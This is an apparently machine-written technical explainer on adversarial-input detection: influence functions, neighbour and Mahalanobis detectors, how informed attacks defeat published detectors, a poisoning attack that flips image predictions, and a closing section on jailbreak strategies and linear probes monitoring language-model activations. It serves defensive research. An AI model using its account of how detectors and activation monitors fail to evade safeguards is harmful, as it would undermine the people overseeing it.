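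The result is the rate at which the loss on t changes as z gets more weight in training. With n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by about −I/n. A negative influence means that z helped, because the loss would rise without z. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

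A model with one weight, θ, shows how influence differs from similarity. Suppose it learns the average of 100 training values, with the loss ½(θ − value)², so that H = 1. The average is 3 and the test value is 2.

| Training value | Distance from test value | Influence | Estimated change in loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| −7 | 9 | −10 | +0.100 | +0.106 |
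| 13 | 11 | 10 | −0.100 | −0.096 |

The training value identical to the test value helps only a little. The value −7 is far from the test value but helps ten times as much, because it pulls the average down towards 2. Outliers have more influence because the model fits them badly and their gradients are large.

The same thing happens with images. Koh and Liang trained the final layer of InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. Some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. In a simpler classifier that compared pixels directly, influence faded with pixel distance, and the helpful images were mostly nearby fish.

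Measuring influence can also reveal the cause of a mistake when inspecting the model's weights does not. Koh and Liang took data on 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving three who had been readmitted to hospital and one who had not. A model trained on these data made wrong predictions for many other children. Its weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for one of the wrong predictions, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

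An attacker who can alter the training data can also exploit influence. In the dog and fish task, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images flipped the predicted label for 335 of 591 test images, with a different change for each test image. This matters for neighbour methods, which rely on the training examples being trustworthy. The altered images hardly moved in pixel space, but in the last feature layer they moved about as far as a typical image lies from its class centre, so Koh and Liang suggest that checking that layer might detect them.

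### How reliable the scores are

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small digit classifier with 2,616 weights, removing each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and training further. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the classifier was far smaller than modern networks, which have millions or billions of weights.

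*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that adding noise to the training data or removing a few examples can substantially reorder influence rankings, especially in deep networks. The inverse in the formula helps explain why. If slightly different data raise the curvature in some direction from 0.001 to 0.002, the factor the inverse multiplies by drops from 1,000 to 500. Such small curvatures are common in deep networks because the spread of the features varies by many orders of magnitude between directions.

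Training is also random, since it starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that therefore treats attribution scores as random variables. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), conventional attribution predicts how a newly started network would behave on average without an example, while fixing the starting weights and the order of the data gives the effect on one particular network. Someone asking about a single decision usually wants to know the latter. Even then, *MathaMAGICal* finds that the validity of the scores depends on how the network was trained, because the exact calculation requires smooth training. Anyone relying on influence scores should probably check them by retraining without a few of the top examples.

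### A detector based on influence and neighbours

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) propose comparing the training examples that most support a prediction with those nearest to the input in activation space. They expect the supporting examples to be among the nearest ones when the image is genuine, and the two sets to differ when it has been attacked. The dog images that helped InceptionV3 recognise a fish suggest that the sets can differ for genuine images too, but Cohen's group found a strong match in their own networks.

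The detector works in three steps:

1. It calculates the influence of the training examples on the prediction and selects the M most helpful and the M most harmful, with M between 10 and 500.
2. It looks up how each of these ranks among the input's neighbours (nearest, second nearest and so on) and how far away it is, either in the layer before the logits or in every layer.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on genuine and attacked images, turns the ranks and distances into a probability of attack.

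For example, if the three most helpful training examples rank 1st, 3rd and 4th for a clean image but 900th, 2,000th and 5,000th for its attacked copy, a detector can identify the attack from these ranks.

Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used six attacks, including the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of all pixel changes. The table gives the AUC with weights fitted on the attack being tested. The DkNN row shows results for a detector that Cohen's group built from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors' p-values in the layer before the logits. The other two detectors use every layer.

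| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 0.878 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence and neighbours | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 0.937 | 0.835 | 0.767 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.784 |
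| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.621 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-100 | Influence and neighbours | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.772 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.749 |

On SVHN, the new detector scored at least 0.96 against every attack. Its clearest lead was against PGD on CIFAR-100. It also worked well on unfamiliar attacks. When it was fitted on FGSM alone and used only the layer before the logits, it scored 0.980 on DeepFool and 0.939 on PGD for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.950 and 0.914 for Mahalanobis. JSMA was the only attack on which another detector did better.

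It is less clear that the match between the two groups of examples explains these results. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the distance to the most helpful examples alone gave an AUC of 0.998, the same as all four kinds of measurement together. Cohen and colleagues found that adding the ranks to this distance did not improve detection. A large distance may only mean that the image is far from its predicted class, which kernel density measures without influence functions. One could test this by replacing the helpful examples with random ones from the predicted class and measuring how much the AUC falls.

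Cohen's group also tried an informed attack and concluded that the detector is robust, because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 91.95% to 90.81%. But this attack pulled the image towards the training examples that supported the original prediction. The detector measures the distance to the examples that support the new, wrong prediction. An attacker would do better to aim for those, so the small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

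The detector is also slow, because it must recalculate the influence of the training examples for each new input. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images, and they acknowledge that real-time use would require a much faster method.

### Units tied to facial features

Neither neighbours nor influential examples identify the features that caused an output. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, tried to use those features to detect attacks on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. They argued that the network should recognise a genuine face by its eyes, nose and mouth, and that an attack must rely on other features.

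For each facial feature, they looked for a set of units that track it, which they call witnesses. For noses, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and kept the units whose activations changed more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the units whose activations changed no more than the median. The witnesses were the units that passed both tests on most of ten photographs. Each layer had fewer than 20 witnesses per feature.

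The detector runs a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other units. If v is a witness's activation, m the lowest activation among the witnesses in its layer and σ their standard deviation, the new value is

v′ = v · ( ε + 1 − exp( −(v − m) / (β·σ) ) )

With the default values of 1.15 for ε and 60 for β, a witness 3 standard deviations above the lowest one is multiplied by 1.20. The detector flags an image if the two copies classify it as different people. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of genuine ones.

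*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) later found the AmI defence completely ineffective, even against attacks not designed to evade it.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) also could not reproduce the published figures with the default settings. Their detection rates were 66% on FGSM and 61% on BIM, compared with the published 91% and 90%. They could match the published figures only by choosing a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't do. They also found that β = 5 detected the Carlini-Wagner images that the default setting had missed, but by their counts it flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the network classified correctly despite the attack. At that setting, the witness in the example above is multiplied by 1.60 instead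 of 1.20, and the second copy's classification differs from the first's on almost every image.

An earlier experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that a unit can respond to different things in genuine and attacked images. They looked at which images most strongly activated individual units. In genuine photographs, one late unit in VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads. Among attacked images, it responded most to pictures of various objects, most of which the network had mislabelled as birds, and it did not respond to attacked pictures of real birds. An explanation that traced the label to "bird's head" would therefore identify the right unit but misdescribe the picture. If VGG-Face behaves the same way, a unit that tracks noses in genuine photographs may track something else under attack, and strengthening it could strengthen the attack.

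### Whether examples help people catch mistakes

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), Ford, Kenny and Keane ran two experiments in which a total of 349 participants judged a digit classifier's answers with or without similar examples. In both, the examples made people see wrong answers as more correct. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes the same pattern in a study by Kenny and colleagues, where examples made errors seem less incorrect but did not change how people saw correct answers.

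That reaction is reasonable for a sloppy 4 that the network classifies as a 9, since seeing a few similar 9s makes the mistake understandable. People can also find an error understandable without accepting it. But someone reviewing flagged inputs needs errors to stand out, and these results suggest that the examples make them stand out less.

*CoProNN* (2024) reports a more favourable result for explanations based on the nearest prototypes of visual concepts. Participants classified ten images by species with the help of a model that was wrong about two of them. Those who saw explanations accepted the model's wrong suggestions 23.53% of the time, compared with 29.27% in the control group. *CoProNN* concludes that the explanations help users identify wrong predictions.

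The evidence for this is weak. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 34 and 41 people accepting 16 of 68 and 24 of 82 wrong suggestions. The difference of 5.7 percentage points would then have a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily explain it. Average scores were also close, at 8.24 and 8.05 out of ten, or about an eighth of a standard deviation apart.

Which examples people see may matter more than whether they see any. Neighbours that all come from the predicted class, like the basketball players, can only make the prediction look plausible. *PCNN* (2023) instead shows the nearest example from each of several likely classes and asks people to accept or reject the top label. A reviewer could, for example, compare an image of a jeep with the nearest pickup truck and the nearest jeep. The paper reports that these explanations improve people's accuracy.

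### When similarity is enough

A common objection to neighbour-based methods is that similarity is not cause. The bias study supports this objection, since the images of basketball players could not show why the network chose its label. But a confidence score only needs to be lower for predictions that are wrong more often, which labelled examples can test directly. Suppose the network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 held-out images whose neighbours mostly disagree with its prediction, but only 20 of 1,000 whose neighbours agree. The score is then useful whether or not those neighbours influenced training. Credibility likewise requires only a comparison with the calibration set.

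This reply is weaker when someone is attacking the system, because the measured error rates and the conformal guarantee no longer apply. Knowing the cause would not automatically solve this problem, because attackers can also target the units that an explanation relies on, as the facial-feature detector shows.

Similarity is also not enough to guide repairs to a network. Deleting the ten basketball images nearest to Obama's photograph might change nothing if the network learned the same association from hundreds of others. A filter can work with the neighbours alone, but an engineer deciding which images to remove or add needs an estimate of how much those images influence the network's prediction, preferably confirmed by retraining.

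## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

A neighbour score or a distance needs a threshold to work as a filter, and the defender can set one without examples of attacks. The defender scores genuine inputs that the network did not train on, then sets the threshold so that the share flagged equals the false-alarm rate the service can tolerate. With 1,000 genuine inputs and a target of 2%, the threshold is the 20th most suspicious score. By the conformal rank argument, the average false-alarm rate stays close to the target as long as new genuine inputs come from the same source.

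### How much genuine data a threshold needs

With 1,000 inputs, a measured rate of 2% has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 1.1% and 2.9%. At a target rate of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 inputs would lie beyond the threshold. To measure a rate that low to within about a tenth of its value, the defender needs roughly 100 inputs beyond the threshold, which takes about 100,000 genuine inputs.

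A single threshold can produce more false alarms for some classes than others, just as conformal coverage can be good overall but poor for one class. To avoid this, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set a separate threshold for each predicted class so that 5% of genuine images exceed it. Classes with fewer than 20 calibration images use a common threshold instead. Their detector wrongly flagged 5.1% to 5.6% of new test images from three small datasets, so the thresholds worked well on new data of the same kind.

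### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, including 100 attacks. The table compares two thresholds, using rates close to those of Carrara's neighbour score on OverFeat.

| Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 80 | 20 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
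| 50% and 2% | 50 | 50 | 19,998 | 0.25% |

At the looser threshold, only about one flag in 1,250 is an attack. At the stricter one, it is about one in 400. In general, if a share p of all inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share t of attacks and f of genuine inputs, then

share of flags that are attacks = p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )

When attacks are rare, this is roughly p multiplied by t/f. The ratio t/f is 8 at the looser threshold and 25 at the stricter one, so a flag at the stricter threshold is about three times stronger as evidence of an attack, though that threshold misses more attacks.

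Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The looser threshold catches 30 more attacks than the stricter one but adds 79,992 false alarms, or about 2,666 per extra attack caught. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 2,666 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible if the filter protects a bank vault but not if it protects a photo album.

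For half of the flags to be attacks at a detection rate of 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.005%, or one genuine input in 20,000. A test on a few thousand genuine images is too small to measure such a rate. Where attacks are common, a much larger share of the same detector's flags are right. If a tenth of the million inputs were attacks, the looser threshold would catch 80,000 of them with 90,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the flags would be right.

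This is why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flagged genuine inputs, or useless if it flagged many of them. They ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. In the example above, a 1% false positive rate would still produce 9,999 false alarms.

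### What to do with a flagged input

Refusing to answer takes fewer resources than any other response, but at the looser threshold the service would turn away 99,990 legitimate requests. An attacker also learns from a refusal that the attempt failed and can try again. If the detector caught 80% of attempts, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten past it. A service that refuses inputs therefore also needs to limit repeated attempts.

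A reviewer can often resolve these cases just by labelling the picture, without having to recognise tampering, because the change in an adversarial photograph is usually too faint to affect how people see it. But at 30 seconds per picture, the review would take 834 hours with the looser threshold and 167 hours with the stricter one. The reviewer should probably label the picture before seeing the network's answer or the nearest training images, since similar examples can make a wrong label look more reasonable.

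A second model can reduce this workload. Suppose a slower check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine inputs. Running it on the inputs flagged at the looser threshold leaves 72 attacks and about 5,000 false alarms, which raises the share of flagged inputs that are attacks from 0.08% to 1.4%. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may well flag the same blurred or unusual photograph, and both can miss the same attack, since an attack made for one network often works on another.

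The right response also depends on how quickly the system must act. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, suggest human review for content moderation, a second proof of identity for face or voice recognition, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. A car has tens of milliseconds to process an image. At 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 2% would produce 36 false alarms a minute, so the car could not stop at every one. It would have to stop only after several suspicious images in a row, or use a much stricter threshold.

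### Storing and searching the training activations

With 256 numbers per image, a neighbour search over a million training images needs about a gigabyte of memory per layer, or 12 gigabytes for all twelve InceptionV3 layers that Carrara's group tested. An exact search compares the input with every stored image, which takes about 256 million multiplications per layer and 3 billion for all twelve, roughly as many as a mid-sized image classifier needs to label the image.

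The hashing in DkNN reduces computation but can miss some true neighbours. Mahalanobis distance takes much less computation and needs only about 16 megabytes for all twelve layers.

Retraining the network changes every representation, so the defender has to recompute the stored data by running all the training images through the network again, and then reset the threshold. A detector that is itself a network doesn't need this stored data. The one in *Learning to Verify* runs the classifier once and a second network once, taking about 0.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

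### Why unaware attackers are a weak test

An attacker unaware of the detector produces one altered image per photograph, and the detector only has to recognise that image. An informed attacker can choose any image within the budget that the network mislabels and the detector accepts. A detector can therefore pass a test against unaware attackers by recognising patterns typical of a particular attack, even if it would miss many other mislabelled images nearby.

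Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detectors. None withstood an attack that took the detector into account. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The least effective detectors used a second network to recognise attacks. One of these caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST that ignored it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes to the input only 10% larger on average.

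The ten included both measures that Feinman's group proposed. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 even against the unaware attacker, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals. Density did much better against a similar attack in the tests by Ma's group, so the result must depend heavily on the network or the settings. On MNIST, density raised the average L2 change that an informed attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people could begin to notice it.

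Dropout uncertainty did best, catching 95% of the unaware attacks on CIFAR-10 and 60% in the first informed test. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why their informed attack had gone badly and designed a better one, which fooled both the network and the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them. A researcher who had stopped after the first informed test could have called the detector fairly robust.

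DkNN, which appeared the following year, was also vulnerable to a stronger attack than the informed one Papernot and McDaniel had included in their tests. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST and compared the two attacks. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of at most 0.2, the original attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 88.9%, and the new one to 17.4%. With changes of up to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

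Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 caught most of the successful attacks, but it missed 28% of those with changes of up to 0.2 and 43% of those with changes of up to 0.3. It also reduced accuracy on genuine digits to 91.2%, which is poor for such an easy task. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, and one that was would probably evade the check more often. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless consider credibility a more robust signal than softmax confidence.

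By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test defences against informed attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors. The original papers had tested almost all of these against informed attackers, but the group still reduced the accuracy of every one well below the published figure.

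The original tests had often reused an attack designed for some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but they had to fit each one to its defence. They conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. Their results show that a claim to have tested a defence against an adaptive attack is weak evidence by itself. They chose the thirteen defences to cover a range of ideas, not at random, so we can't conclude that every published defence would fail.

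### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Papernot and McDaniel interpreted their own informed test more favourably. Their attacker knew the training set and tried to make the image's first-layer representation resemble that of an image from another class. This fooled DkNN on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. In the examples of successful attacks they examined, every image was either ambiguous or now looked to a human like the wrong class.

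If that were generally true, the method would be a success. A 4 that an attacker has altered until it looks like a 9 is a 9 for most purposes, so a network that classifies it as a 9 is correct. Papernot and McDaniel argue that the field should define permitted changes by what people perceive, because a limit on pixel changes can allow changes that alter an image's true class.

But their observation may reflect the attack more than DkNN. Early layers respond to visible shapes, so an attack that copies another image's early representation will tend to copy its shapes too. Sitawarin and Wagner did not restrict their attack in this way. With an L2 limit, their attack often changed the digit's shape, for example by closing the top of a 4. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it usually spread the change over the whole image without altering its meaning. Neither group asked people to label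 the images, so how often an informed attacker has to change an image's meaning remains unmeasured.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Repeated failures can't prove that the next detector will fail too, but there is a mathematical reason to expect robust detection to be hard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large, though the conversion may take an enormous amount of computing time.

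Let g be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it answers each input with either a label or "reject". Call g robust at a genuine input x, with true label y, if two conditions hold:

- g gives x itself the label y
- g gives every input within distance d of x either the label y or "reject"

Now build a classifier h that never rejects. Given an input z, it works as follows:

1. If g gives z a label, h gives the same label.
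2. If g rejects z, h searches all inputs within distance d/2 of z for one that g doesn't reject, and gives that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, h picks a label at random.

The claim is that wherever g is robust within d, h gives the right label to every input within d/2.

To prove it, take any z within d/2 of x. If g gives z a label, the label must be y, because z is also within d of x. If g rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within d/2 of z and g accepts x. The search may find a different input w, but the triangle inequality limits how far w can be from x:

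distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ d/2 + d/2 = d

Since g accepts w and w is within d of x, its label must also be y. So h is right in every case.

An example on a line shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose a genuine cat is at 0 and d = 2. g answers "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5, rejects all other inputs within 2 of the cat, and answers "dog" beyond that. If an attacker moves the cat to 0.9, g rejects it, and h searches from −0.1 to 1.9. The only inputs that g accepts in that range are cats, so h answers "cat". If the attacker moves it to 1.2, h searches from 0.2 to 2.2, which includes both cats and dogs, so h may get it wrong.

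Engineers know the same relation from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust within d/2 can be turned into a detector robust within d. The detector rejects an input whenever some other input within d/2 of it gets a different label. A genuine input x passes, because every input within d/2 of it has the same label. Suppose an attack within d of x also passed, but with a wrong label. Every input within d/2 of the attack would then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between the attack and x. But the midpoint is also within d/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such attack can pass. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equivalent, apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance.

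### What the reduction does and does not rule out

The proof lets us check whether a detector's claimed robustness at some distance is believable, by comparing it with the best robust classifier at half that distance. It does not rule out robust detectors. People recognise altered photographs easily, so robust classification must be possible somehow.

To make this comparison, Tramèr adds up the ways in which a defended system can fail:

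robust accuracy ≥ 100% − missed attacks − false alarms − ordinary mistakes

One CIFAR-10 detector he examines misses at most 19% of attacks with an L2 length of up to 4, raises false alarms on at most 20% of genuine images, and misclassifies 5% of them. Its robust accuracy would therefore be at least 56%, which would imply that a classifier exists with the same accuracy against attacks of length up to 2. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at that length.

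He made the same comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best at the time. The table lists four familiar examples alongside the best classifiers as of 2021.

| Detector | Test | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman's density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
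| Lee's Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10, 20 levels per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Many of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst case. The comparison therefore shows that nobody should expect the same detection rates against an informed attacker, but the original measurements may still be correct.

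The argument's weak point is computing time, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network and so nobody could run h. Perhaps very slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, in which case a good detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this. Classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 already classify every attacked *training* image correctly but fail on new ones, which suggests that building robust classifiers requires more data rather than more computing power.

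More recent theory weakens that reply a little, at least in principle. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct tasks in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is provably more robust than any defender who publishes a fixed model. But the tasks are artificial and allow many valid answers per input, and the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary image classification.

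The reduction also requires a true measure of distance, one that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy it. The reduction doesn't apply to a detector that only has to catch attackers who are unaware of it, or to the detection of unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes, so a detector can be good at all of these without implying anything remarkable.

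### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Verify* is a recent attempt to design a detector for informed attackers from the start. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy, the verifier, on attacks that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. An input is suspect if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. The table shows the percentage of informed PGD attacks that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attacks targeted each detector directly and made changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

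| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 38.8 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The verifier is far better than the others, but it still misses more than half of the attacks. Its results were nearly the same against two other attacks that had the same budget but were not used in its training.

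The claim is modest but believable, since its figures pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the system accepts 57.2% of the attacks, wrongly flags 5.6% of genuine images and mislabels 7.0%, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30%. The best classifier at half the distance had already reached 79% in 2021.

This robustness comes from adversarial training, as the link between detection and classification would suggest, and internal activations contributed nothing to it. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the training on informed attacks, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in one run. During training, the attacks also imitated the activations typical of the target class, and leaving out this imitation raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83.

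Detection also depends on the kind of change. Against a Carlini-Wagner-type attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier caught 62% on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an L2 length of 1.7, so the limit of 3.0 allowed longer changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so at full size the same change has a length of 5.2, which is above the limit.

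Zhang and colleagues aim instead for a guarantee. Suppose a network's design ensures that a change of length r to the input can shift the gap between any two class scores by at most K × r. To change the network's answer from "cat" to "dog", an attack has to erase the cat score's lead and then give the dog score a lead. Those two leads add up to at most K × r, so the dog score can't lead by more than that. With K = 1 and r = 0.5, for example, if "cat" started with a lead of 0.3, "dog" can end with a lead of at most 0.2. A detector that flags every input whose top class leads by K × r or less therefore catches every successful attack of length r, however the attacker found it.

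Here the threshold follows from the attack budget rather than from genuine data, so the defender can't choose the false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, with a network built to satisfy the condition, the detector wrongly flagged 10.5% of genuine images for an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3, 58.5% for 0.5 and 95.0% for 1.0. The guarantee holds, but the false-alarm rate is currently tolerable only for tiny changes. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value by less than half a brightness level.

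For ordinary networks nobody knows a useful value of K, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it around each input. With a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, this method flagged every attack they tried, including informed ones, but the guarantee applied to only 62% to 83% of those attacks. At a budget of 0.5, it also flagged about 93% of genuine images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced that false-alarm rate to 32% for one of their two detectors.

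### A checklist for a claimed detector

These questions apply to any paper or product that claims to detect adversarial inputs.

1. Did the test include attacks that played no part in fitting the detector? In their work on CLIP, for example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far fitted a detector on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks. The new attacks should differ in kind, so fitting on FGSM and testing on BIM is not enough.
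2. Did someone design an attack for this particular detector, and try again when the first attempt failed? It also matters what the attacker knew. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection of 84% to 90% against an attacker who knows the design but not a secret key, so the figure holds only while the key stays secret. Public code makes it easier for others to repeat the attempt.
3. How many false alarms does the detector raise on genuine inputs that differ from the calibration data, such as pictures from a new camera or in bad light? With MACS, for example, even mild corruption raised the share of flagged images well above the intended 5%. *Learning to Verify* has no such test.
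4. Does the detector beat softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and simple filtering on the same images, with an equally serious attack on each?
5. What share of attacks does it catch at a stated, low false-alarm rate, and how many false alarms would that mean at the expected rate of attacks?
6. Do the results extend beyond handwritten digits, unlike those of kernel density?
7. Would the claim imply a classifier far better than any known one at half the distance? If so, the likeliest explanation is that the attack in the test was too weak.

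## Applying the idea to language models

A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token and adds one token to the text. Each token has its own representation at every layer. An image classifier with 40 layers produces 40 representations of a photograph to compare with the training data. A language model with 40 layers produces 40,000 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and 40 more for each token of the answer.

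The attacks differ too. The usual one is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. It may put a forbidden request inside a story, spread it over several turns of a conversation or hide it in a long document. The attacker isn't limited to small changes to an existing input, because nobody expects a prompt to resemble an earlier one.

A neighbour score is hard to apply to language models. An open-ended answer has no predicted class to look for among the neighbours' labels, and ordinary training text has no labels such as "harmful" or "correct". There is also too much training text to store easily. Even at 256 numbers per representation, a trillion tokens would take up about a million gigabytes for a single layer. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) add in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*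 that developers seldom publish this text, and that a model may do badly on parts of it. In that case, resemblance to the training text would be poor evidence that an answer is right.

### From neighbours to probes

Most methods therefore replace the search with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The defender collects a few thousand labelled prompts or answers, runs them through the model, stores the activations and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe is the logistic regression that Lee's group used to combine layer scores, applied to a representation x with weights w and a constant b:

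p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability of the label, such as "harmful". With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the point (2, 1) has a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 before σ is applied, which gives a probability of 0.88. The point (0, 1) has a score of −2, which gives a probability of 0.12.

A probe takes very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate small language model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

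However, the probe no longer checks whether the input resembles anything in its training data. In the example, the point (4, 2) gets a score of 5 and a probability of 0.99, even if no training example was near it. A linear probe's confidence increases as a point moves further from the boundary, so, like softmax, it can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

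A probe gives one score per token, but the defender needs one verdict per prompt. The simplest rule averages the scores. Another takes the highest. Between the two are rules that first smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens and then take the highest smoothed value. One of these uses an exponential moving average, which updates a running value at each token j:

EMAⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·EMAⱼ₋₁

Suppose a probe scores ordinary tokens at −2 and harmful ones at 4, and flags a prompt whose combined score is above 0. The table compares the rules on a short and a long prompt that each contain a harmful passage of ten tokens, and on a harmless prompt in which one token scores 4 by accident. The moving average uses α = 0.5.

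| Rule | Harmful passage, 100 tokens in all | Harmful passage, 10,000 tokens in all | Harmless, one stray token in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.40 | −1.99 | −1.94 |
| Highest score | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest moving average | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Highest average over ten tokens in a row | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |

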